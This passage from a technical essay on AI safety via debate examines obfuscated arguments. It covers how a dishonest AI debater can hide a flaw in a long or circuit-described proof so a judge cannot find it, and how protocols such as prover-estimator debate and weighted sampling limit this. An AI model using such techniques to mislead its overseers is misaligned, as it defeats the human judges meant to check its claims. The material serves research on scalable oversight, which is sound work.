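The subclaims must also be nearly independent. If all ten come from the same witness, they are likely to be true or false together, and assuming all of them adds little to assuming one. They also must not contradict one another. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an obfuscated argument has to spread its probability of error over many leaves. That is easy for prime factors, but the commenter suspects it may often be hard elsewhere, in a way debaters could recognise, because an elaborate lie tends to contradict itself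 quickly.

The recipe has little experimental support. Barnes told Filan that the team had written several such arguments and judged by eye that a practised debater could produce them, but that they had not firmly established this and other people need not be convinced. Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same work, writing that obfuscation emerged naturally in it, which suggests that debaters in some settings would tend to obfuscate.

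Barnes was more doubtful by 2025, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) that the recipe plausibly does not work for arbitrary propositions, given some "relatively weak assumptions about the structure of the debaters' knowledge". Barnes listed this among the reasons obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice. The doubt concerns only the informal recipe, since the logical construction has a proof.

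Barnes did not name the assumptions. One candidate is that a debater who knows why an answer is wrong usually also has some idea which of two subclaims is false. If the honest debater can pick the false one 60% of the time at each level, they reach the false leaf of a 20-level argument only about once in 27,000 attempts. At 90%, they reach it 12% of the time. The dishonest debater could bring that back down to one in a million by extending the argument to about 131 levels, but would then need 131 relevant subclaims in a row, each still uncertain given everything above it.

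## Very long proofs described by short programs

In a formal proof, every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A judge can check such a line without asking whether it is relevant or plausible, so a dishonest debater who argues formally doesn't have to invent subclaims that sound right. The debater can even present a proof far too long to write out by handing over a short program that prints any requested line. Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2017), in *Towards a Unified Complexity Theory of Total Functions*, gave the name Wrong Proof to the task of finding the error in such a proof.

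### The Wrong Proof problem

The program is a circuit, a network of gates that compute "and", "or" and "not". It takes a line number with n binary digits and outputs the formula on that line, along with the numbers of the earlier lines that the formula supposedly follows from. The proof therefore has 2^n lines. Its last two lines state A and "not A". The rules never lead to a contradiction when applied correctly, so at least one line does not follow from the lines it cites.

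Once someone names a bad line, anyone can confirm that it is bad. They run the circuit on the number of that line and the numbers of any lines it cites (at most two), then compare the resulting formulas with the list of rules. They also check that the cited lines come earlier in the proof, because otherwise two false lines could each be justified by citing the other.

This problem can arise in a debate. Suppose the dishonest debater submits a circuit that prints a proof of a false statement A, and the honest debater has an ordinary short proof of "not A". Together, the two proofs lead to a contradiction. The honest debater has checked every line of the short proof, so the error must be in the one the circuit prints. This conclusion is as certain as the consistency of the rules. Nobody doubts that the rules of elementary logic are consistent, but mathematicians have to assume it for stronger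 systems, such as the axioms of set theory.

If the dishonest debater had to write out the whole proof, the error would be easy to find. A program could check the lines one by one in time roughly proportional to the proof's length, and Fleming and colleagues point out that this works for any proof system. Even a billion lines could be checked in about the time it took to write them. But a circuit with a few thousand gates may describe a proof of 2^200 lines, and going through them all would still take 2^200 checks. The error stays hidden because the description is so much shorter than the proof, rather than because of the number of steps alone.

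### A false line copied along a chain

*Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (Li, Li and Ren, 2024) shows how to hide an error in this way using only resolution, the proof method that derives P from "P or Q" and "P or not Q". The construction starts from the iteration problem, in which a circuit gives each number from 0 to L − 1 a pointer to a number in the same range, and the last number points to a smaller one. The task is to find a number that points either to a larger number or to a smaller number that points to itself. Such a number must exist, because the pointers followed from the last number can't keep going down forever.

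To turn the pointers into a proof, take the axioms "P or Q" and "P or not Q". They don't contradict each other, since both are true if P is. The circuit looks up where i points, and where that number points in turn, and then prints line i as follows:

- If i points to itself, the line states P and cites the two axioms, which is a valid step.
- If i points down to a number that does not point to itself, the line states a contradiction and cites the line it points to. That line also states a contradiction, so this is a valid copy.
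- If i is a solution of the iteration problem, the line states a contradiction and cites an axiom. This step is invalid, because no single axiom implies a contradiction.

The last line always states a contradiction, although the axioms are consistent. Here is an example with eight lines:

| Line | Points to | Statement | Cites | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | P | both axioms | yes |
| 1 | 1 | P | both axioms | yes |
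| 2 | 1 | contradiction | "P or Q" | no |
| 3 | 3 | P | both axioms | yes |
| 4 | 2 | contradiction | line 2 | yes |
| 5 | 5 | P | both axioms | yes |
| 6 | 6 | P | both axioms | yes |
| 7 | 4 | contradiction | line 4 | yes |

Line 7 copies its contradiction from line 4, which copies it from line 2. Line 2 is the invalid step because it has no basis for the contradiction.

Repeated halving, which found the bad line in the ledger, doesn't work here. Line 0 is true and line 7 is false. Checking lines 3, 5 and 6, which are all true, suggests that the error is at line 7, but line 7 correctly copies another false line. Halving would work if every false line cited the line just before it, because all the false lines would then come after all the true ones. A dishonest debater therefore needs pointers that jump unpredictably. With 2^200 lines, the chain can be extremely long, and nobody knows a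 general way to find its end much faster than by following it. Fleming and colleagues describe the iteration problem as widely believed to have no polynomial-time algorithm.

Many practical searches have this form. Suppose delivery routes are numbered from shortest to longest, and each points to a slightly shorter route that differs in only a few stops. The chain then ends at a route that no small change can shorten. Problems of this kind form the class PLS (polynomial local search).

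The conversion also works in the other direction. Suppose the honest debater knows truth values that make all the axioms true, such as "P is true" in the example. The debater can then tell whether any line is true. If a false line follows correctly from the lines it cites, at least one of those must also be false, so the debater moves to that one and repeats the test. Each move leads to an earlier line, so the search must end at an invalid step. Li and colleagues conclude that finding the error in a resolution proof is as hard as the iteration problem, up to polynomial factors.

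The error is therefore hidden differently from the one in the false factor claim about RSA-2048. The honest debater there can't tell which claims are false, although only 1,024 correct choices are needed to reach the false leaf. In the resolution proof, the debater can recognise every false line, but the path may have 2^200 steps. If the debaters knew which line comes halfway along the chain, they could halve the dispute, much as they can with the counts of primes. No general method is known for finding that line without following half the chain.

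### When the lines themselves are hard to evaluate

Richer proof systems can also make it infeasible to tell whether a line is true. *The NP Search Problems of Frege and Extended Frege Proofs* (Beckmann and Buss, 2017) studies Frege systems, the textbook kind of logic in which A and "if A, then B" together give B. If every line is short, the honest debater can set all the variables to false and evaluate any line, so finding the error is again no harder than the iteration problem.

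Beckmann and Buss therefore also allow exponentially long lines. The checker can't read a whole line, so they attach to each parenthesis the position of its partner. A few positions in the proof are then always enough to show a mistake. For example, four positions and the pointers stored there can show that two pairs of parentheses overlap incorrectly.

Extended Frege systems keep the lines short but allow abbreviations. A line may introduce a new variable to stand for a formula, and later abbreviations may use earlier ones. After exponentially many abbreviations, a single variable can stand for the result of an exponentially long computation. The judge doesn't need to work out whether that variable is true, which would be infeasible, because the rules concern only the form of the lines. Goldberg and Papadimitriou's system goes further and lets a line define a new function in terms of earlier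 functions.

### Turning existence principles into wrong proofs

Goldberg and Papadimitriou use these definitions to build proofs with two parts. The first correctly proves that a certain kind of object exists. The second is an incorrect proof that none exists, which supposedly checks every candidate. All the errors are in the second part, and each one reveals an object of that kind.

The pigeonhole principle shows how this works. With more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. The correct part proves this by removing one pigeon and one hole at a time. For example, if pigeons 1, 2, 3 and 4 go into holes 3, 1, 2 and 2, respectively, pigeons 3 and 4 share hole 2.

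1. Remove pigeon 4 and hole 3. Pigeon 1 has lost its hole, so it takes pigeon 4's place in hole 2. Pigeons 1, 2 and 3 are now in holes 2, 1 and 2.
2. Remove pigeon 3 and hole 2. Pigeon 1 has lost its hole again. It can't take pigeon 3's place, which was in the same hole, so the rule sends it to the highest remaining hole, hole 1.
3. Pigeons 1 and 2 are now both in hole 1, the only one left.

The shared hole at the end can be traced back to one at the start. Pigeon 1 moved to hole 1 because it had been sharing hole 2 with pigeon 3. Pigeon 1 was in hole 2 only because it had taken pigeon 4's place, so pigeons 3 and 4 originally shared hole 2. With 2^n pigeons, the argument needs about 2^n stages, each defining a new arrangement from the previous one. Every stage follows the same rule, so a small circuit can print all of them.

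The faulty part goes through the pairs of pigeons in order. Each main line states that none of the pairs so far shares a hole, and cites the previous main line and a check of the next pair. In the example, the check of pigeons 3 and 4 is wrong. Finding an error in the combined proof is therefore as hard as finding two pigeons in the same hole. If the pigeons are inputs to a hash function and the holes are its outputs, that means finding a collision.

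The same method works for the other principles that define the main classes of total search problems:

| Class | Why a solution exists | What to find |
|---|---|---|
| PPP | there are more pigeons than holes | two pigeons in one hole |
| PPA | a network has an even number of points with an odd number of links | a second such point, given one |
| PPAD | a directed network with an unbalanced point has another | another unbalanced point |
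| PPADS | the same principle | a point with the opposite imbalance |
| PLS | a directed network without loops has a sink, a point with no way out | a sink |

A point is unbalanced if it has different numbers of incoming and outgoing links. The proof for parity removes points two at a time, and the proof for sinks lowers a ceiling on the pointers one step at a time. PPAD is best known for its connection with economics, because finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is as hard as any problem in the class. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy alone. A dishonest debater could therefore claim that a particular game has no equilibrium and defend the claim with a proof whose errors are as hard to find as an equilibrium.

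Goldberg and Papadimitriou describe their results as implicit in earlier work on bounded arithmetic, but value their own system because its conversions are more direct. Jan Krajíček introduced exponentially long proofs described by circuits in 2004. Beckmann and Buss showed that PPP, PPA, PPAD and PPADS all reduce to finding an error in an exponentially long Frege proof, so a weaker proof system is enough for these classes. Thapen (2025), in *How to fit large complexity classes into TFNP*, describes the Frege version as a class that contains the standard ones, and expects it to contain almost any natural combinatorial problem.

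These results also relate the difficulty of finding an error to the strength of the reasoning needed to prove that one exists. S^1_2 is the weakest theory on this scale, and a proof in it that AKS is correct would give a factoring algorithm.

| Theory that proves an error always exists | Finding the error is no harder than |
|---|---|
| S^1_2 | a polynomial-time calculation |
| T^1_2, which adds ordinary induction | the iteration problem |
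| U^1_2, which also reasons about exponentially large sets | finding an error in an exponentially long Frege proof |
| V^1_2, which has stronger induction for such sets | the same, with abbreviations |

So if an honest debater can prove by very simple reasoning that the opponent's argument contains an error, the debater can also find the error. An argument can therefore be obfuscated only if proving that it contains an error takes more complex reasoning.

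### Factoring and other hard cases

Factoring fits into this scheme, but less neatly than the pigeonhole principle. Goldberg and Papadimitriou note that the known reductions from factoring to PPP and PPA use random choices. Factoring also reduces directly to Wrong Proof, because work in bounded arithmetic has formalised short certificates that a number is prime. Anyone who could find errors in circuit-generated proofs could therefore factor RSA-2048. Nobody has reduced Wrong Proof to factoring, so Wrong Proof may be hard even if factoring is easy.

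The faulty part of the proof is the easy part to build. For 8051, its main lines state that no number from 2 to 3 divides 8051, then that none from 2 to 4 does, and so on up to 89. The step that adds 83 is wrong because 83 divides 8051. Goldberg and Papadimitriou prove that the same method can produce, for any formula, a proof that the formula has no solution. The proof is correct if the formula has no solution, and otherwise any error in the proof reveals one.

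There is probably no comparable recipe for proofs that a formula does have a solution. Applying one to a formula without a solution would produce a proof with an error, and the error's position would be a short certificate that no solution exists. Every unsolvable formula would then have such a certificate, so NP would equal coNP, which few researchers expect. The honest debater therefore needs a specific reason to believe that a solution exists, such as the pigeonhole principle or a primality test, while the dishonest debater can use the same mechanical method to deny that there is one, whatever the formula.

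One-way permutations can be used to generate hard cases. Goldberg and Papadimitriou's pigeonhole problem takes a circuit with n input bits and n output bits and asks for either an input that gives all zeros or two inputs that give the same output. Given a one-way permutation f and a random output y, one can build a circuit that computes f(x) and then flips each bit of the result where y has a 1. Since f is a permutation, no two inputs give the same output, so the only solution is the x for which f(x) = y. Converting this problem into a wrong proof gives an argument whose errors all reveal the preimage of y, and the dishonest debater can make a new argument by picking another y.

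### A proof too short to be right

In all these examples the flawed proof has a false conclusion, but an honest debater can also know that a proof is wrong when its conclusion is true. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that any resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle for n + 1 pigeons and n holes has at least c^n lines, for some constant c greater than 1. Any shorter purported proof must therefore contain an error, even though the principle is true.

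Li and colleagues study how hard it is to find this error. Any formula in n variables has a brute-force resolution proof that splits into cases variable by variable, so the number of lines doubles at each level. To shorten the proof, the arguer pretends that 2N objects can be named with only N labels and that each object can be recovered from its label. After each doubling, the arguer uses these labels to reduce the 2N lines of the new level to N. The whole proof then has about N × n lines, and every invalid step reveals an object that can't be recovered from its label.

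This trick alone hides little, because N labels can recover at most N of the 2N objects, so checking a randomly chosen object reveals an error at least half the time. Li and colleagues make the search harder by requiring the searcher to solve an iteration problem to find each label. They prove that for any formula without short resolution proofs, finding the error in a proof that is too short is at least as hard as this combined problem. For the pigeonhole principle and several other well-studied formulas, it is exactly as hard.

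### Asking for a certificate

Krajíček's original construction, the implicit proof, includes a safeguard that Wrong Proof leaves out. As *Consistency of circuit evaluation, extended resolution and total NP search problems* (Krajíček, 2015) describes it, the circuit comes with a certificate, an ordinary, written-out proof that every line the circuit prints is valid. A circuit that prints an invalid line can't have a correct certificate, and a program can find the mistake in an incorrect certificate by reading it through. A judge who insists on certificates can therefore reject every argument built from Wrong Proof.

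Once there is a certificate, the long proof may not be needed. Fleming and colleagues show that implicit resolution proofs are equivalent to written-out proofs in G_1, a stronger system whose lines can also be claims that some combination of truth values exists. This means a program can translate either kind of proof into the other with only a polynomial increase in size. An honest debater with a certified resolution proof of 2^200 lines could therefore submit a written-out G_1 proof instead.

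The rule would also exclude some correct arguments. If a formula has no solution, the mechanical proof that checks every candidate is correct, but a certificate for it would be a short proof that no solution exists. Unless NP equals coNP, every proof system leaves some of these formulas without a short proof. The judge would have to reject correct circuit-generated proofs for those formulas because, like flawed proofs, they would have no certificate.

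### What P = NP would change

In all the constructions so far, the flaw has a short description, such as a factor, an input or a line number, and is quick to check once found. This is a weakness because it makes finding the flaw an NP search problem. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm would find every such flaw.

The algorithm would find the line number one binary digit at a time, much as the interval questions would find a factor of RSA-2048. In the eight-line example, it would determine whether any invalid line has a number starting with 0 (yes), then 00 (no), then 010 (yes), which identifies line 2. Each question is about whether something quick to check exists, so each could be answered quickly if P equalled NP. A proof with 2^200 lines would take 200 questions.

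Even if P and NP differ, errors in circuit-generated proofs might be easy to find. Nimrod Megiddo showed that no total search problem can be NP-complete unless NP equals coNP. To see why, suppose that someone could turn any list of constraints into a wrong proof in which each error revealed either a solution or the fact that there is none. For a list without a solution, the line number of an error would be a short certificate that no solution exists. Assuming that P and NP differ is therefore not enough to guarantee that obfuscated arguments exist. That requires a stronger assumption, such as that one-way permutations exist or that factoring is hard. Goldberg and Papadimitriou also cite a result of Hubáček and colleagues that hard-on-average NP problems lead to hard-on-average total search problems.

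### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

P versus NP remains open, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, was refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis was that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT, where each constraint involves three unknowns, needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases with n unknowns. Cook (2026) reported the refutation in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* the day after OpenAI announced it, and Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) called it that week's big news on their blog, *Computational Complexity*.

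Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n), which grows more slowly than any exponential function of n but far faster than any polynomial. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reached the same conclusion with an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered. The algorithm is deterministic, also counts the solutions, and comes with a formal version in Lean. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

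These algorithms don't speed up any search that a debater could run. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's paper that the version achieving the main bound tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 unknowns and constraints. That number has 39,457 digits, so no computer could store an input large enough to benefit. The theoretical consequences are larger. Many proofs that particular problems are hard assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) or a stronger version of it, and they no longer show that those problems are hard.

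One-way functions do not depend on the hypothesis, because they require only that inverting the function take more than polynomial time, which is compatible with a running time of exp(n/√log n). As with factoring, a dishonest debater can offset a faster algorithm for 3-SAT by choosing a larger problem. For example, if an algorithm took 2^(n/√log n) steps, with logarithms to base 2, it would take as long to solve a problem with about 39,000 unknowns as exhaustive search would take with 10,000.

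Translating other problems into 3-SAT also makes them larger. A formula expressing "this input gives that SHA-256 output" needs an unknown for nearly every intermediate bit of the calculation, so it has tens of thousands of them. With 20,000 unknowns, the same running time would be about 2^5300 steps, while trying inputs one by one takes about 2^256. 3-SAT algorithms would have to become enormously faster before they were the better way to find a preimage.

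The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis weakens the general case for hardness assumptions, because the hypothesis rested on the same kind of evidence as the others, a long record of unsuccessful attempts. The refutation doesn't disprove the other conjectures, but such a record is now weaker evidence than it seemed before October. An honest debater relies on this kind of evidence when telling the judge that nobody could have found the flaw.

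## Asking for odds on each step instead of the location of the error

In all these constructions, the dishonest debater wins in much the same way, by splitting a claim into q subclaims that neither side can settle, typically with exactly one false. The rules then require the honest debater to identify the false one. An honest debater who can't do that can still give odds on each subclaim. Asking for odds instead removes most of the dishonest debater's advantage, but it also counts against many honest arguments.

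### When "I don't know" is a possible answer

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the common form with two oracles, imaginary devices that answer any question in one step. One stands for human judgement and the other for what the AI debaters know. Each can answer yes, no or "I don't know". The debaters' oracle can answer every question the human one can, and some others.

Every answer from the debaters' oracle has a longer justification in steps that people can judge. If an argument uses 1,000 of these answers and each takes 1,000 steps to justify, writing everything out takes a million steps. In a recursive debate, the first debater lists the 1,000 answers, the opponent disputes one, and the first debater writes out only that answer's justification, so 2,000 steps are enough.

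This saving disappears if the oracle would reply "I don't know" to all 1,000 questions. The dishonest debater writes down yes or no anyway and gets one answer wrong, but neither side knows which one. The opponent then has to work through every justification, which again takes a million steps.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the first debater write out all million steps at the start. That is impractical when an AI system has learned a shortcut. In the post's hypothetical example, the justification is as long as a language model's entire training data, but the model reaches its answer in a tiny fraction of the time needed to write that justification. The difficulty comes from the limits on the debaters, not from the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that with all-powerful debaters, a judge can settle anything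 that debate can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question.

### Betting on the estimator's mistakes

In prover-estimator debate, the two sides have different jobs. The prover defends an answer and splits it into subclaims. The estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true and never has to name a false one. The debate goes as follows:

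1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is right.
2. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. A random draw with these probabilities decides which subclaims count as true, and a fixed rule determines whether the current claim follows. The prover bets that the estimator's earlier probability for that claim was too high or too low.
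5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.
6. After the last round, the judge checks the remaining claim directly, and the prover bets in the same way on the estimator's probability for it.

The prover wins the size of the error if it bets in the right direction, loses that amount if it bets in the wrong direction, and may also decline to bet. It gets a small reward at the start if the estimator agrees with the answer. Later bets count for more. The estimator loses whatever the prover wins.

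Suppose the dishonest prover uses the interval argument about RSA-2048. The prover divides the possible factors into ten ranges that are equally likely to contain the smaller factor, and claims that each range contains no factor. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 0.9. If the judge checked one of these claims, it would be true nine times in ten. Over ten such checks, a bet that 0.9 is too low would win 0.1 nine times and lose 0.9 once, for an average of zero. A bet that 0.9 is too high would also average zero.

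Splitting again shrinks the estimator's errors. Each of the hundred narrower ranges has a 1% chance of containing the factor, so the estimator gives 0.99 and is off by 0.01 for all but one of them. In general, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the typical error is 1/q after one round and 1/q² after two, so the prover can gain almost nothing.

The bet in step 4 doesn't help the prover either, provided the estimator accounts for how the claims are related. Exactly one of the ten is false, so the right probabilities, each assuming that the earlier claims are true, are 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and so on down to 1/2 and 0. A draw with these probabilities always includes a false claim, which agrees with the estimator's initial certainty that RSA-2048 is not prime. If the estimator gave 0.9 each time regardless of the earlier claims, all ten would come out true in 35% of draws, and the prover could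 profit from the mismatch.

The honest side therefore needs to know only that a factor exists, which a primality test can show. It also doesn't need a trapdoor instance, so the method extends to claims about SHA-256 for which nobody can make one. The estimator can use the coin-tossing model to get its probabilities for the claim that no 266-bit input hashes to all zeros.

A planted flaw would break this reasoning. A prover who knows which range contains the factor can choose that claim, bet that 0.9 is too high and win 0.9 when the judge checks it. When a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, Irving replied that the estimator must know what the prover knows, for instance by being a similar model that can read the prover's reasoning or context. If the prover is a much stronger or very different model, the guarantee does not hold.

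### Estimators for any prover

The interval argument is easy for the estimator because it is obvious how little each side knows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed prover, there is an estimator that gives probabilities the prover can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions that come up.

The construction starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. If the prover could use some test to distinguish these probabilities from the true answers, the construction adjusts the probabilities to remove that advantage. It repeats this until no useful test remains, which takes only a limited number of adjustments. The estimator is a list of these adjustments, each of which uses the prover's own strategy, so its size depends on the prover's abilities and not on how hard the subclaims are.

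Nobody can carry out this construction in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It proves only that a good estimator exists, so training would have to find one in some other way. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists this among its open problems. The institute thinks an exponential-time procedure is probably unavoidable in general, and asks what natural assumptions would allow a faster one.

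### Stability

Asking for odds also gives a dishonest estimator a new way to lie. Suppose the prover is honest, all 99 subclaims are true, and the conclusion needs all of them. The estimator can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. The probability it gives each subclaim is then off by only 1/99, but the probability it implies for the conclusion is 0 when it should be 1.

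Stability measures how much small errors like these can change the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, starting from the true answers, changing the probability of every subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε.

For a conclusion that needs all of its q true subclaims, ρ = q. ρ is at least q because the lie just described changes the probability of each subclaim by 1/q and that of the conclusion by 1. ρ is at most q because the chance that at least one subclaim is false is no more than the sum of their individual chances of being false, which is q × ε.

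A conclusion that needs only a majority of its subclaims to be true is more stable. If two thirds of the subclaims are true, ρ = 4, because overturning the majority means denying at least a quarter of the true ones, as in the example of the published papers. An estimator who is certain that the majority fails is therefore off by at least 1/4 on average across the true subclaims. One who is off by at most ε on each can assign failure a probability of at most 4ε. For a narrow majority of 50 in 99, ρ = 50.

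The payoffs in a debate with a single split show what this means for an honest prover. If the designers set the rewards for arguments with ρ = 4, the last bet counts in full, the bet on the random draw counts a quarter, and the reward for initial agreement is 1/16. The prover's average payoff is then:

| The prover's argument | Estimator accepts the conclusion | Estimator denies it |
|---|---|---|
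| Sound: a majority of 99 subclaims is enough, and 66 are true | 0.063 | at least 0.25 |
| Sound: all 99 subclaims are needed | 0.063 | 0.010 |
| Flawed: all 99 are needed, and one is false in an unknown place | 0.073 | 0 |

The estimator wants the prover's payoff to be low, so it accepts the first argument and denies the other two. An honest proof that needs every step therefore fails along with the dishonest one. The honest prover earns slightly more, because they can safely bet that any subclaim's probability is too low. But each further level divides that gain by 99, and after three levels it is about one in a million.

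The honest argument about RSA-2048 is a proof of this kind. One wrong calculation among up to 4,094 can invalidate the primality test. Running the test with 20 different bases doesn't help, even though any single run would prove the number composite. The estimator can claim that each run contains one error in an unknown place, and its estimate for each calculation is then off by only about 1 in 4,094.

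Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback because their protocol cannot tell true conclusions from false ones when the argument is unstable. The honest prover needs only one stable way to split the claim, but must be able to answer all the resulting subclaims. This second condition rules out an algebraic trick that Irving mentioned in the comments, which rewrites a problem in terms of polynomials so that each claim has plenty of independent support. The prover might be unable to answer the rewritten claims.

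### An error in the first definition

The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the original authors for the revision of July 2026. The first definition limited the error in each subclaim's conditional probability given the answers to the earlier subclaims, while the corrected one limits the error in each subclaim's overall probability.

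In the example with 66 true subclaims out of 99, the majority fails if 17 of the 66 are false. If every conditional probability is off by at most 0.1, doubt about some true subclaims can't raise the doubt about another above 0.1, and the chance of 17 or more being false is at most about 1 in 5,000. But if only the overall probabilities are limited this way, an estimator can link its doubts by assigning a 39% chance to a random group of 17 being false and a 61% chance to all 66 being true. Each true subclaim's overall probability then falls by only 0.1, while the conclusion's falls by 0.39.

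Under the first definition, this argument seemed to shrink errors on the way up to the conclusion, as the theorem required. Under the corrected definition, errors can grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so the rewards have to grow by the same factor from one round to the next.

### The two guarantees

The corrected proof gives one guarantee for honest provers (completeness) and another against dishonest ones (soundness). Let d be the number of levels and P the share of questions the prover answers correctly.

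- Completeness: a prover who answers every subclaim correctly and uses a ρ-stable argument gets an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- Soundness: for every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff below P/ρ^(d+1) + η, even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

Here η is a margin of error that can be as small as one likes, but a smaller η requires a larger estimator. In the proof, the estimator's size grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η². Completeness allows for a small share of questions on which the prover can't answer every subclaim or the argument isn't stable.

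The completeness proof shows that the estimator does best by being honest. If it denies a true answer, it avoids the initial reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), but it must then either contradict itself at the next random draw, where the bet counts ρ times as much, or spread the lie over the subclaims. Stability means that its largest error on a subclaim is at least 1/ρ times its error on the claim above. Since the next bet counts ρ times as much, postponing the contradiction doesn't help, and the estimator loses more by lying than it gains.

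If all 99 subclaims are needed at each of three levels, the argument has 970,299 leaves, and an honest prover's guaranteed payoff with ρ = 99 is about 1/96,000,000. With two-thirds majorities and ρ = 4, the guaranteed payoff is 1/256. This matters for training because the difference between an honest prover's reward and a dishonest one's is at most about as large as the guaranteed payoff, and detecting a tiny difference takes a very large number of debates.

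The soundness bound is of little use for splits as wide as 99, though, because the factor 2^(3q) is then about 10^89 and the estimator that the theorem guarantees exists would be impossibly large. The theorem is useful only when each claim has a few subclaims. For example, if each claim has three true subclaims and any two are enough, then ρ = 1.5 and 2^(3q) is only 512. Thirteen such levels give about 1.6 million leaves and an honest payoff of at least 1/292.

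### Whether this solves the original problem

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes found the paper's title, which promises to avoid obfuscation, "a bit misleading" and expected the authors to change it. The July 2026 revision keeps the title, though its abstract says the protocol mitigates the problem.

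Irving agreed with Barnes's comment and discussed the experiments still needed. Jacob Pfau asked for more explanation and suggested two possible reasons for Barnes's view. Barnes might already have known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, though the result should still be news to most people who knew of the problem. Or Barnes might think that a proof that a small estimator exists is too weak to matter in practice.

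Barnes confirmed the first reason, saying that the 2020 post was about how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones. The post never claimed that it would be unsafe for a judge to ignore every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes also said that the new protocol does not solve the post's examples. Barnes and Christiano's earlier description of honest arguments that are large, conjunctive and impossible to search supports this reading.

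Pfau's point still has some force. A dishonest debater could use an obfuscated argument to win or force a draw under the older rules, but gains nothing on average by using one under the new rules if training finds a good enough estimator. The new rules still put honest provers at a disadvantage when their only arguments are unstable, and the size of this problem depends on how often that happens.

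According to Barnes, a full solution would have to separate two kinds of argument. In the first, the argument's structure matches the debaters' own understanding, so they could quickly tell which branch contained a flaw if there were one. In the second, they could not. Barnes sees this as the main difference, apart from length, between the two arguments about RSA-2048. Mathematicians have general concepts that let them quickly judge whether a proposed lemma in the primality proof is right, but they have no comparable way to tell which range contains a factor. A protocol that could detect this difference would let the judge also trust honest arguments that are long and fragile.

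### Sampling subclaims instead of estimating them

Also in 2026, Chen, Li, Xun and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol that drops the probabilities, in the paper that proved the limit on random checks. The first debater splits the claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. If ρ for those answers exceeds an agreed limit, the opponent can win at once by demonstrating this. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on it.

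The random choice uses a weight for each subclaim, set so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total and the sum of all the weights is as small as possible. This minimum sum is ρ. If 66 of 99 subclaims are supposedly true and a majority is needed, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. If all 99 are needed, each gets a weight of 1, for a total of 99.

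If the claim is false, the wrongly answered subclaims have a total weight of at least 1, so choosing a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, the opponent reaches a false leaf with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For three levels of two-thirds majorities, this is at least 1 in 64, and 300 repetitions all miss the false leaves less than 1% of the time. If every subclaim is needed, the chance is 1 in 970,299, the same as for one leaf chosen at random.

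The opponent only has to know how the conclusion depends on the answers, not which answers are wrong. The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, because they hold for each question instead of on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depended on the particular prover, so training would have to keep adapting the estimator to the prover.

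The new protocol does not extend to unstable arguments. Li and colleagues prove that if the judge's verdicts are a black box, every protocol of this kind needs on the order of ρ^d checks. The limit on random checks is one case of this result. So no protocol in this setting can do what Barnes asked for with substantially fewer checks.

The proof compares a sound argument with a flawed one, and the first debater says exactly the same things for both. A protocol that met Barnes's request would have to make the debater behave differently in the two cases, presumably by testing what the debater can work out. Li and colleagues raise a similar idea when they ask, as an open question, whether the opponent could exploit the first debater's limited computing power.

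They also mention a second way around the limit, using the inner structure of the judge's verdicts. They consider this implausible for human judgement, since it would amount to reading the code that a person's mind runs on. But they cite a July 2026 construction by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi that works when the verdicts have a suitable algebraic structure. In the arguments about RSA-2048, the judge's checks are multiplications and divisions, which anyone can write as a short program, so the black-box limit does not rule out a better protocol for these arguments.

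## How far the constructions carry over to ordinary questions

People will mostly ask AI systems about other things than factors and hash functions, such as whether a program is safe to install or what a foreign text means. For an obfuscated argument to work on a question of this kind, four things have to be true:

1. There is a cheap way to know that the conclusion is false. Conservation of energy, for example, tells a physicist that a perpetual-motion machine can't work, whatever the inventor's calculations say.
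2. The conclusion splits into subclaims that share the doubt fairly evenly, so that each one looks almost certainly true.
3. Nothing the honest debater knows gives a cheap clue to the false subclaim.
4. To the judge, the argument looks like the arguments that honest debaters give.

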